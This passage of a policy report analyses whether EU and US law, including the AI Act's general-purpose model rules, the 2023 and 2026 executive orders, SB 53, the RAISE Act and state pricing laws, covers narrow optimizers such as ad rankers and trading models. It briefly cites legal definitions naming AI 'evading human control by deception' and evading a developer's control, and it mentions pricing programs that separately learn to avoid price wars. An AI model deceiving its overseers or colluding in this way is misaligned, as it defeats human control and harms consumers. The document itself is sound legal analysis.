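The Office can, however, impose procedural duties by order. Under Article 75a, it can require a company to give access to its AI system, explain how it works, and keep data and documents needed to check compliance. It can also inspect premises and fine companies that disobey its decisions. Article 75a does not limit these powers to high-risk systems, so the Office could examine an ordinary ad ranker to check whether it manipulates people or whether its provider has classified it correctly.

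The Office could use this kind of access to answer questions that outside researchers have had to study by buying ads, such as how much of the skew in job advertising comes from the platform's predictions. But it could not yet use the high-risk duties to make the platform correct any such skew it found.

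## Do the EU rules on general-purpose models reach them?

The high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, so they do not cover a product-ad ranker or a trading model, however large. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models depend on what the model can do. The provider of such a model must document it, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also poses "systemic risk", the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

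### The Commission's two-part test

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of various other systems or applications. The definition sets no numerical threshold. It mentions but does not require training by "self-supervision at scale", in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, such as the next word in a sentence. The text published by Osborne Clarke shows that the July 2026 amendments left the definition unchanged.

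The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test that companies can check more easily. A model is probably general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP
- it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. It set the threshold at 10²³ because companies typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The consultation draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which academics and non-profits had trained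 for research, were not typical of the models it wanted to cover.

The second condition, on modality (the kind of output a model produces), matters more for learned optimizers. The Commission's reason is that a model that generates language can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes those that work from text because they can produce almost any picture a user describes.

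The test is only indicative. In exceptional cases, a model that passes it can do only a narrow set of tasks and so is not general-purpose. A model that fails it can still be general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Large models that the Commission leaves out

The Commission illustrates the limits of the test with models trained on 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. It leaves out all of the following, provided that each can do only the tasks described:

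| What the model does | Passes the two-part test? |
|---|---|
| Plays chess or video games | No, wrong kind of output |
| Models weather or physical systems | No, wrong kind of output |
| Transcribes speech | Yes, but too narrow |
| Reads text aloud | Yes, but too narrow |
| Generates music from lyrics and other text prompts | Yes, but too narrow |
| Generates sound effects, with poor-quality speech | Yes, but too narrow |

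The Commission also leaves out models that sharpen images or fill in damaged parts of them.

The transcription example shows that producing text is not enough to make a model general-purpose. A transcription model writes fluent sentences, but it only converts speech into text. The chess and weather examples are closer to learned optimizers. A game-playing model selects actions to win, much as an ad system selects ads to raise conversions, and a weather model forecasts the state of a physical system, much as Amazon's models forecast where warehouse robots will be. The Commission sets no upper compute limit on these exclusions, so its reasoning would be the same for a chess model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP.

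### Why 10²⁵ FLOP makes no difference to a narrow model

A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have them once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

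The provider can try to rebut the presumption, for instance with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading ones. It can't do so by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk. The provider can count those safeguards towards its duty to reduce that risk.

These rules apply only to models that are already general-purpose. If a trading firm used 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, to train a model that only forecasts share prices, the presumption would not apply and the firm would not have to notify the Commission.

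The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach within the EU market and the number of users. An advertising model could score highly on several of these. GEM, for example, has trillions of parameters and influences the ads on Facebook and Instagram.

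But Article 51(1) lets the Commission designate only "a general-purpose AI model", so a narrow model can't be designated even if it meets the criteria. For advertising, this limit matters more than the compute threshold, because the Commission may designate a general-purpose model whose *impact* is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are weaker. If GEM were general-purpose, its reach might be enough for designation.

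### Is an advertising model general-purpose?

GEM's training compute is probably above 10²³ FLOP and may be above 10²⁵, but GEM fails the modality condition because it produces neither language nor pictures. Kuaishou's advertising model is slightly harder to classify because it generates a code for each ad. The Commission counts code as text, but it presumably means programming code. A string that identifies one ad can't be used to hold a conversation or explain anything, so the Commission's reason for the modality condition doesn't apply to it.

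To cover GEM, a regulator would have to argue that it is one of the exceptional models that are general despite failing the test. The case for this is respectable. Article 3(63) doesn't mention language. GEM learns from ads and ordinary posts, and it supports different objectives, such as app installs and purchases, on more than one product. Meta calls it a foundation model and transfers what it learns to hundreds of other models, which looks like integration into "a variety of downstream systems".

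Recital 98 also supports coverage. It treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Training a model to predict the next item in a person's history is arguably a form of self-supervision.

But this argument would also bring the weather model under the rules. A weather model can have billions of parameters, learn by predicting the next state of the atmosphere, and forecast wind, rain and temperature for farmers, airlines and power companies. Yet the Commission treats weather modelling as a narrow set of tasks. GEM's objectives differ from one another in about the same way as wind and rain forecasts do, since they all involve estimating how a person will respond to an item on a screen. Supplying hundreds of other models does not widen the range of tasks if those models all make the same sort of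 estimate.

Neither the Act nor the Commission defines a "task", so a court could decide that a model with many advertising objectives performs enough tasks to be general. It would then have to explain why a model that plays many video games isn't general. Advertising models like GEM are therefore very probably outside these rules, as are price-forecasting models and Amazon's warehouse models.

Even if a court found GEM to be general-purpose, Meta would have a strong argument against the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP, because GEM would be compared with the most advanced general-purpose models and presumably can't answer a question or write software. The Commission would probably have to designate it for its impact instead.

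### Recommenders that start as language models

The answer is less clear when a company builds its recommender from a language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind and YouTube adapt a trained language model in three stages to pick candidate videos to recommend.

First, they give every video a short sequence of codes, based on its content and on which other videos people watch with it. They then add these codes to the language model's vocabulary and continue training the model on about 260 billion tokens. Half of the training examples come from people's watch histories and half from information about the videos, such as titles and captions. This teaches the model to connect the codes with words. Finally, they train it to produce the codes of the next video a person is likely to click on, favouring clicks that score well on a reward they designed. PLUM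 now selects long and short videos on YouTube.

After the second stage, the model can still write ordinary text and learn a new task from a few examples. It therefore meets the modality condition at that point, and the remaining question is compute. He and colleagues tested versions with up to about 900 million active parameters, meaning those that work on any one token. For that size, the standard formula puts the second stage at

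6 × 9 × 10⁸ × 2.6 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is little more than a hundredth of 10²³. But the original training of the language model also counts. For a model of the same size, that training alone would pass 10²³ FLOP if it used more than about 18.5 trillion tokens. That amount is realistic, since one of the Commission's examples of small language models was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

### When a company adapts its own model

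The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, the first long training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same "lifecycle". The Commission expressly mentions fine-tuning "for specialisation".

Suppose Google turns one of its own general-purpose language models into a video recommender. On the Commission's reading, Google is still developing the general-purpose model rather than making a new, narrow one, so it must keep the model's documentation up to date to cover the adapted version. If the original model poses systemic risk, Google must also keep assessing that risk.

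Google could argue that the last stage of training leaves a model that only picks videos, and that the Commission's exception for narrow models should therefore apply. He et al. monitored how far the second stage weakened the model's general language abilities, so they were evidently concerned about some loss. The Commission has not said whether a model can stop being general-purpose during its lifecycle. The broad reading fits the text better, because the text lists specialisation as part of the lifecycle, but the transcription example shows that the Commission cares about what a model can actually do.

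The lifecycle rule would also matter for a model that trains continuously. If GEM were general-purpose, Meta would have to count the updates as well as the first month of training, since the Commission tells providers to track compute throughout the lifecycle. This is open to some dispute, because recital 111 describes cumulative compute as covering work done "prior to deployment". Using 8-bit arithmetic would not lower the total, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

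Distillation, however, can keep a model's cumulative compute low. A company that starts a recommender from a language model's existing weights must count the compute used to produce those weights, but it can leave that compute out if it distils the language model into a new, smaller one. The two recommenders might choose the same videos for the same people. But the Commission also lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another, which suggests that a distilled model might sometimes belong to the original's lifecycle.

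Applying these rules to a recommender would do little about the harms of ranking. The basic duties concern documentation and copyright, and neither governs which videos YouTube recommends. The systemic-risk duties cover negative effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, but the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A feed can make people angrier at the other party without such capabilities, and X's ranking was already selecting angrier tweets in early 2023.

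### When another company adapts it

Some companies adapt another company's model. Kuaishou, for example, built OpenOneRec, a family of openly released recommenders, on language models from Alibaba, another Chinese company. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if it has changed the model significantly. As a guide, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

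That threshold is high for a recommender. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A company that adapted it would have to train it on more than 12 trillion further tokens to become its provider. A second stage of 260 billion tokens, the length of PLUM's, would use 0.7% of the original compute.

If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. The 1.7-billion-parameter example would reach the lower figure after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens, still more than twelve times as many as PLUM's second stage used.

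A recommender that trains on new data every day could eventually reach these amounts. The Commission does not explain whether years of daily updates count as one modification or many small ones. A company that did reach them would have to document only its own changes and the new data, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the heavier duties would also apply to the modified model.

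Two companies could therefore run nearly identical recommenders and have different duties, because one started from its own language model and the other from a competitor's. The Commission reasons that small modifications are unlikely to change a model's capabilities or risks much, and that the original provider already has duties for the original model. This makes sense for a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to answer in a different tone, but it is less convincing for a recommender, because a comparatively small amount of training turns a model that writes text into one that determines what a large audience watches.

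### Models that never leave the company

The rules on general-purpose models apply to providers that place such models "on the market", whereas the rules on AI systems also apply to a company that puts a system into service for its own use. A platform might therefore argue that the general-purpose rules do not apply to it because it has not supplied its model to anyone.

Recital 97 is written to prevent this. When a company builds its own general-purpose model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) breaks the exception into three conditions, all of which must hold:

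- the company uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others
- the use does not affect people's rights
- the model does not pose systemic risk.

A general-purpose model that chose videos on YouTube, ranked ads or dispatched couriers would fail the first condition, because that work is part of the service. A firm that trades only with its own money has a better claim to the exception. If it trained a language model to read company reports and news for its price forecasts, it could argue that the model serves no outside customer and affects nobody's rights. A firm that also trades for clients would find that harder to argue. Neither firm could use the exception for a model with systemic risk.

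Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is unpersuaded by the objection that Article 2 mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems and not for models. It reasons that a developer that uses a model internally will normally have built it into a system, which brings in recital 97. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. This is probably right, though a company could point out that the rule appears in a recital. Article 3(10) itself defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", and the Court of Justice has not yet decided whether a company can supply a model to itself.

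### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission does not appear to have revised its 2025 guidelines as of early December 2026. Its online FAQ repeats the thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third rule and the treatment of internal use. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and markets change, and has said it may use benchmarks to judge generality. A benchmark of language and reasoning would not change GEM's status.

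The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers that had placed a model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

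The July 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Office would therefore supervise both a recommender like PLUM and the language model behind it. For GEM, the Office would more likely have to rely on its powers over AI systems on very large platforms. It might use those powers to find out how much compute GEM has used, but Meta would not take on any new duty just because GEM had passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

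## Do US federal actions and state AI laws reach them?

The EU's compute thresholds and the main US state laws on large models apply only to general-purpose models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was arguably broader. It required companies to report on the largest models, and its interim threshold applied to "any model" above a set amount of compute. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order had one test for what a model is and another for how much compute was used to train it, and a narrow optimizer can meet one but not the other.

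### A definition and a threshold in the same order

The order took its definition of AI from a federal statute. In govinfo's copy, AI is a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people define. Ad rankers, dispatch software and price forecasters all do this. The order also defined an "AI model" to include components that use statistical techniques, so logistic regression, whose status is disputed in the EU, would clearly have counted as one.

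The reporting duties concerned a much smaller group, "dual-use foundation models". According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- its training data are broad
- it generally uses self-supervision
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts
- it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

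The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control by deception.

Meta's advertising model, GEM, has enough parameters if its trillions of sparse parameters count. It still would not have met the definition, because predicting responses to ads and posts is not a dangerous ability and does not apply across a wide range of contexts.

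A trading model could more plausibly have met the last condition. The order mentioned "national economic security" and introduced its examples with "such as", so the list was not complete. A government lawyer could have argued that a model able to destabilize markets posed a serious risk of this kind. But a model that only forecasts prices would have failed the condition about contexts, however much damage it could do.

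The interim rule left out all of these conditions. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and computing clusters companies had to report. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting requirements applied to "any model" trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

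Read literally, this covered a model that only ranked ads or forecast share prices, if it was large enough. By the earlier estimate, GEM would take about 19 months to pass the threshold. The order didn't specify whether a company should add up years of continuous updates, so Meta could have disputed the total.

Meta could also have disputed the literal reading. The threshold only determined which models were subject to "these reporting requirements", and the requirements were about dual-use foundation models. Companies had to report their plans for training such models, who held the weights, how the weights were protected from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. A company with a large ad ranker could have replied that it had no dual-use foundation model, so it had nothing to report.

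The biological threshold counts somewhat against that reply. By the standard formula, a model with 5 billion parameters that trains on 3.4 trillion units of sequence data takes about 10²³ FLOP:

6 × 5 × 10⁹ × 3.4 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²³

Such a model would cross the threshold but have too few parameters to meet the definition. If the definition still applied, the government would have learned nothing about the model, even though the order set a threshold a thousand times lower specifically for biological models. The interim rule could therefore have reached a narrow advertising or trading model, but nobody settled whether it did.

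### Reporting the computers instead of the model

The same order had a second reporting rule that depended even less on a model's purpose. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The interim rule covered machines in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

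The cluster assumed for GEM would have been too small. At the chips' rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 4,000 of them have a maximum of

4,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ = 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

which is 9% of the threshold. About 44,000 of these chips would reach it. The order did not specify the precision, though, and the chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a company counting that way would reach the threshold with about 22,000.

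This matters most for trading. Suppose a US firm had 25,000 GPUs, roughly XTX Markets' number, all of the type assumed here and in one data center. The cluster would have been below the threshold if measured in 16-bit arithmetic and above it in 8-bit. If it was above, the firm would have had to report it even if it used the chips for a thousand small forecasting models, none of which came near 10²⁶ FLOP. The government would have learned that a trading firm had that much computing power, but not what the models did.

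The order also called for a rule requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model "shall be considered" to have that potential if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of the size described above. This wording leaves less room for argument than the rule for developers. A foreign trading firm's price forecaster that passed this threshold would have counted as a potential cyber threat purely because of its size. The cloud company's duty to report would have begun only once Commerce had issued regulations.

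### The June 2026 order tests for hacking ability

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 no longer uses compute to decide which models are covered. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", a term the order doesn't define.

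Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

The order does not require a covered model to be general-purpose. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says these models are "best described" as highly capable general-purpose ones, but that is the think tank's own description. A model that could only find and exploit software flaws might well qualify. An ad ranker, a route planner or a price forecaster would not, whatever its size, because it cannot find or exploit those flaws.

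The order also fits these systems badly because it is built around release. GEM and in-house trading models never leave the companies that built them, so they have no release date to count back 30 days from.

A recommender built from a language model is harder to classify. If Google adapted a language model that met the NSA's threshold, the original could be a covered model. Whether the adapted version was covered would presumably depend on how much hacking ability it kept after being trained to pick videos. Google would need to test for that, since it couldn't infer the answer from the compute total or the product's purpose.

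### What has happened under it

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much stronger step by sending an export control directive to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The directive required a license before any export or transfer of two named models, Mythos and Fable, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to providing access to them, unprecedented.

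Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone for 19 days. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls at the end of June after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

On June 26, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI complied with a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wider launch in early July. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, because other developers saw what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the order of events supports its point that "voluntary" doesn't fully describe the process.

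The administration finished the framework in early August. Companies can submit closed models for review, and the framework does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government has not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret, and in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. In November the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two sides (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

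Because of the secrecy, a rule for other kinds of model could exist, but this is unlikely because the order concerns only cyber capabilities and the models publicly known to have gone through the process are all general-purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. This gives the director wide discretion over borderline cases, which do not include ad rankers.

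De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing models one at a time misses risks that arise when many interact. This objection matters more for learned optimizers. Her examples are AI agents that call on one another's services, but it also applies to trading models that amplify a crash together.

Export controls could in principle cover more systems than the framework. The June directive named two models regardless of whether they met a general definition, so a similar directive could name an advertising or trading model. Commerce would still need a national security reason. It might find one in a model that revealed sensitive information about Americans, but not in a rise in ad conversions. The license would also restrict who could have the model rather than how it ranked ads.

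### When a federal agency is the customer

Federal agencies follow separate rules when they buy or use AI. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda that treat AI inside ordinary products in opposite ways.

Memorandum M-25-22, on buying AI, excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". The phrase comes from the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2022 as part of a defense bill. The act gives two examples, a word processor and a map navigation system. The navigation system is close to this report's subject because it can use learned traffic forecasts to choose a route. Congress evidently saw it as an ordinary tool that agencies should be able to buy without special procedures.

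Agencies apply the exclusion by asking whether a product is widely available to the public, rather than specialized or customized for government, and whether it has substantial purposes apart from its AI. A standard navigation app easily qualifies for the exclusion, but a route planner that a contractor builds for an agency's own vans does not, even if both use the same model.

Advertising is less clear. Suppose an agency buys recruitment ads on Instagram. Anyone can buy the same service, so it passes the first part. Meta could argue that the service's main purpose is to show ads, and that AI only helps choose the audience. But choosing the audience is much of what an advertiser pays for, and the service would be far less valuable without its learned models. An agency could reasonably decide either way.

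Under Memorandum M-25-21, on using AI, no system is too simple to count as AI because of its type of model, number of parameters or amount of training data. A small regression model counts, but software that only follows rules written by people does not. The navigation app could therefore fall outside the rules when the agency buys it but within them when an employee uses it.

Being covered brings few duties by itself. The main duties, such as testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight, apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. This category would include AI that decides who receives a benefit, but rarely AI that chooses a van's route.

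Neither memorandum binds Meta, Amazon or a trading firm in its private business. An agency can write conditions into a contract, but they apply only to what the company supplies under it. The exclusion in M-25-22 therefore leaves a gap in the rules for government software purchases but doesn't change how the law treats the companies that run the software.

### California and New York require generality as well as compute

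States have passed far more AI legislation than Congress. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The Trump administration has tried to discourage such laws with an executive order, published on govinfo, that makes states with "onerous AI laws" ineligible for some federal broadband money and tells agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants. The order puts pressure on state legislators, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

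Two of these laws concern the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and the amended version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

Under SB 53, a "frontier model" is a "foundation model" trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. A foundation model must be trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. GEM doesn't qualify as a foundation model, for much the same reason it falls outside the EU's rules, and neither does a price forecaster, even one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

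SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A general-purpose model could therefore cross the threshold after its release if the company kept training it. This makes no difference for GEM, which falls outside the law before its operations would be counted.

Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If Meta trains a language model that qualifies as a frontier model, it takes on these duties as a company, but they cover its frontier models and not GEM.

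Even if GEM were covered, the duties would address few of the harms that researchers have found in advertising. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes in one of a few listed ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The list does not include showing job ads unequally or making feeds angrier. A crash could easily cost more than $1 billion, but a forecasting model that contributed to one would not normally have done any of the listed things.

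New York's legislature originally chose a wider definition. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 covered any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, even if the model was not general-purpose. A run of that size would take about 55 million GPU-hours on the 4,000 GPUs assumed for GEM. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $165 million, so a narrow model of this size would have met both conditions.

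The amended act follows California's definition, so it excludes narrow models. This change removed little protection, because the original duties also concerned mass casualties and billion-dollar disasters. But the original act would have required a company with a very large ad ranker to consider whether the ranker could cause such harm.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to influence AI policy elsewhere in the US and abroad. If other states copy the law's definition, they will also exclude narrow models.

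### Laws about decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI Act defined its scope by how a system was used rather than by its size. It covered software that was a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before its main duties had begun. The replacement, a narrower law on automated decisions, applies from January 2027. Its coverage still depends on whether the technology materially influences a consequential decision about a person.

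Choosing who sees an ad for shoes is not a consequential decision, and neither is trading with a firm's own money. Ads for jobs and homes are a less certain case. A platform can argue that it decides only who sees the ad, while the employer or landlord decides who gets the job or home. Someone who never saw the vacancy might reply that the platform had already made the decision that mattered. The platform's argument fits the term better, because the person has not yet applied for anything.

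California's privacy regulations explicitly exclude advertising to a consumer from their definition of "significant decisions", which covers decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must tell people about it, let them opt out in most cases, and explain the results on request.

The regulator's draft of November 2024 would have covered profiling people for behavioral advertising, which means choosing ads based on what someone has done. The regulator dropped this provision in 2025, after businesses objected to the scope of the rules. The omission was therefore deliberate, and a later regulator could reverse it without writing a new definition of AI.

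These rules treat delivery work more strictly than ads. Employment decisions include setting pay and assigning work to employees, so the rules may cover a dispatch system that does either automatically. California's test is whether the technology processes personal information and replaces human judgement, rather than whether the criteria are neutral, as in the European Commission's draft. Personal information includes an employee's location.

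A job ad on Facebook can fall outside the privacy rules but still be covered by California's employment discrimination rules. Since October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have made clear that employers may not use automated systems to discriminate, and they list directing job ads to targeted groups as one example of what such a system might do. The regulations bind employers and their agents. Whether a platform is an agent when its own predictions skew the audience is open to dispute, particularly if the employer asked for everyone to see the ad.

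### Laws about prices

The newest state laws on pricing software apply whether or not the software counts as AI. In New York, a business that uses an algorithm to set an individual's price from their personal data must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The statute defines an algorithm as a computational process that uses a set of rules, which includes hand-written rules. The law can therefore cover software with no learned part, which would probably fall outside the EU AI Act.

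The notice requirement depends on the use of personal data. A shop that uses such data to raise prices for customers who seem likely to pay more must display the notice. A shop that assigns prices at random to see which earns the most does not have to, even if its customers pay different amounts for the same milk. The price differences that Consumer Reports found on Instacart alone do not show which of these was happening. A petrol station that shows every driver the same price does not have to display the notice either.

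California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, deals with coordination between competitors. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method used by two or more businesses that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business to adopt the price it recommends.

Suppose two petrol stations in California buy the same pricing software, which uses data from both to recommend prices. The software is probably a common pricing algorithm, but a prosecutor would still have to show an agreement or coercion to win a case. If each station instead runs its own program, and the two programs separately learn that price wars reduce profits, there is no common algorithm. The second case more closely resembles the trading simulation by Dou and colleagues.

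New York has gone further on rented homes. A law in force since December 2025 restricts landlords' use of software that coordinates rents, but it doesn't cover shops or petrol stations.

### How each system fares

The table shows how these federal actions and state laws apply to the running cases. Trading models and ad rankers may still be subject to securities, consumer or civil rights law.

| Instrument | Ad ranker | Dispatch or route planner | In-house trading model | Retail pricing software |
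|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, definition (revoked) | No | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14110, interim model rule (revoked) | Arguably, above 10²⁶ | Arguably, above 10²⁶ | Arguably, above 10²⁶ | Arguably, above 10²⁶ |
| Executive Order 14110, cluster rule (revoked) | Only the cluster, if large enough | Only the cluster, if large enough | Only the cluster, if large enough | Only the cluster, if large enough |
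| June 2026 order | No, without advanced cyber capabilities | No, same reason | No, same reason | No, same reason |
| M-25-22, agency purchases | Unclear when an agency buys ads | Custom tools yes, ordinary navigation apps no | No | Only if an agency buys it |
| M-25-21, agency use | Only in an agency's own use | Only in an agency's own use | No | Only in an agency's own use |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No, not general | No, not general | No, not general | No, not general |
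| Colorado's law from 2027 | No for products, doubtful for jobs and homes | Possibly, if it affects access to work | No | No for ordinary goods |
| California privacy rules | No, advertising excluded | Possibly, for employees' work or pay | No | No for ordinary goods |
| California employment rules | Job ads, if an employer or its agent uses it | Possibly, if it discriminates against workers | No | No |
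| New York price disclosure | No | Only if it sets prices from personal data | No | Yes, if it uses personal data |
| California AB 325 | Not for ranking | Only if it sets prices | Not if only one firm uses it | Yes, if competitors share it and there is an agreement or coercion |

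## Do sector laws already govern them?

AI laws place few duties on an ad ranker, a route planner or a price forecaster, but one can argue that this leaves no gap, because other laws regulate these systems by what they do. The same sell orders lower a share price equally whether a neural network or a ten-line rule sent them, so a securities regulator has little reason to treat the two differently. Laws that regulate by what a system does avoid the dispute over logistic regression and the word "infers". Many of them already apply, while the AI Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. A securities regulator is also likely to know more about order books than a general AI regulator.

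This argument works well for trading, less well for advertising and feeds, and poorly for much of logistics. In all three fields, the laws mainly require companies to disclose information, assess risks, stay within limits or let a person review a decision, and they rarely require anyone to find out what an optimizer has learned to do.

### Trading: software that sets any part of an order

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically sets individual parameters of an order with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, when, at what price and in what quantity. The definition applies regardless of how the software arrives at them.

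The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, treats almost any automation as algorithmic trading, except simply routing an order to an exchange or processing a completed trade. If software chose the price, the trading counts as algorithmic even when a trader approves each order. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is excluded, provided that no algorithm then handles the order. Machine-learning models that never place orders are included if they influence the algorithms that do.

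MiFID II therefore avoids several problems with the AI Act's definition. A forecaster that feeds hand-written trading code is part of algorithmic trading whether it is a deep network or a linear regression. A fixed rule that a programmer copied from a network's results is also part of it. A firm that keeps its model in-house is still covered. The main duties also apply to exchange members that don't need authorisation as investment firms, and a firm that rents its software remains fully responsible for it.

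The basic duty is in Article 17, under the heading *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*. Firms must have controls that stop their systems from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. A more detailed regulation, known as RTS 6, sets out what this involves. Its chapters on *General Organisational Requirements* and resilience require a firm to do the following:

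- Before using an algorithm, test it away from live trading to ensure that it "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working under market stress. The firm must also set limits on prices, order values, positions, and the number of instruments and exchanges.
- While trading, automatically block orders that are too large or too far from a set price. Both the trader and independent risk staff must watch for disorderly trading, and the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality".
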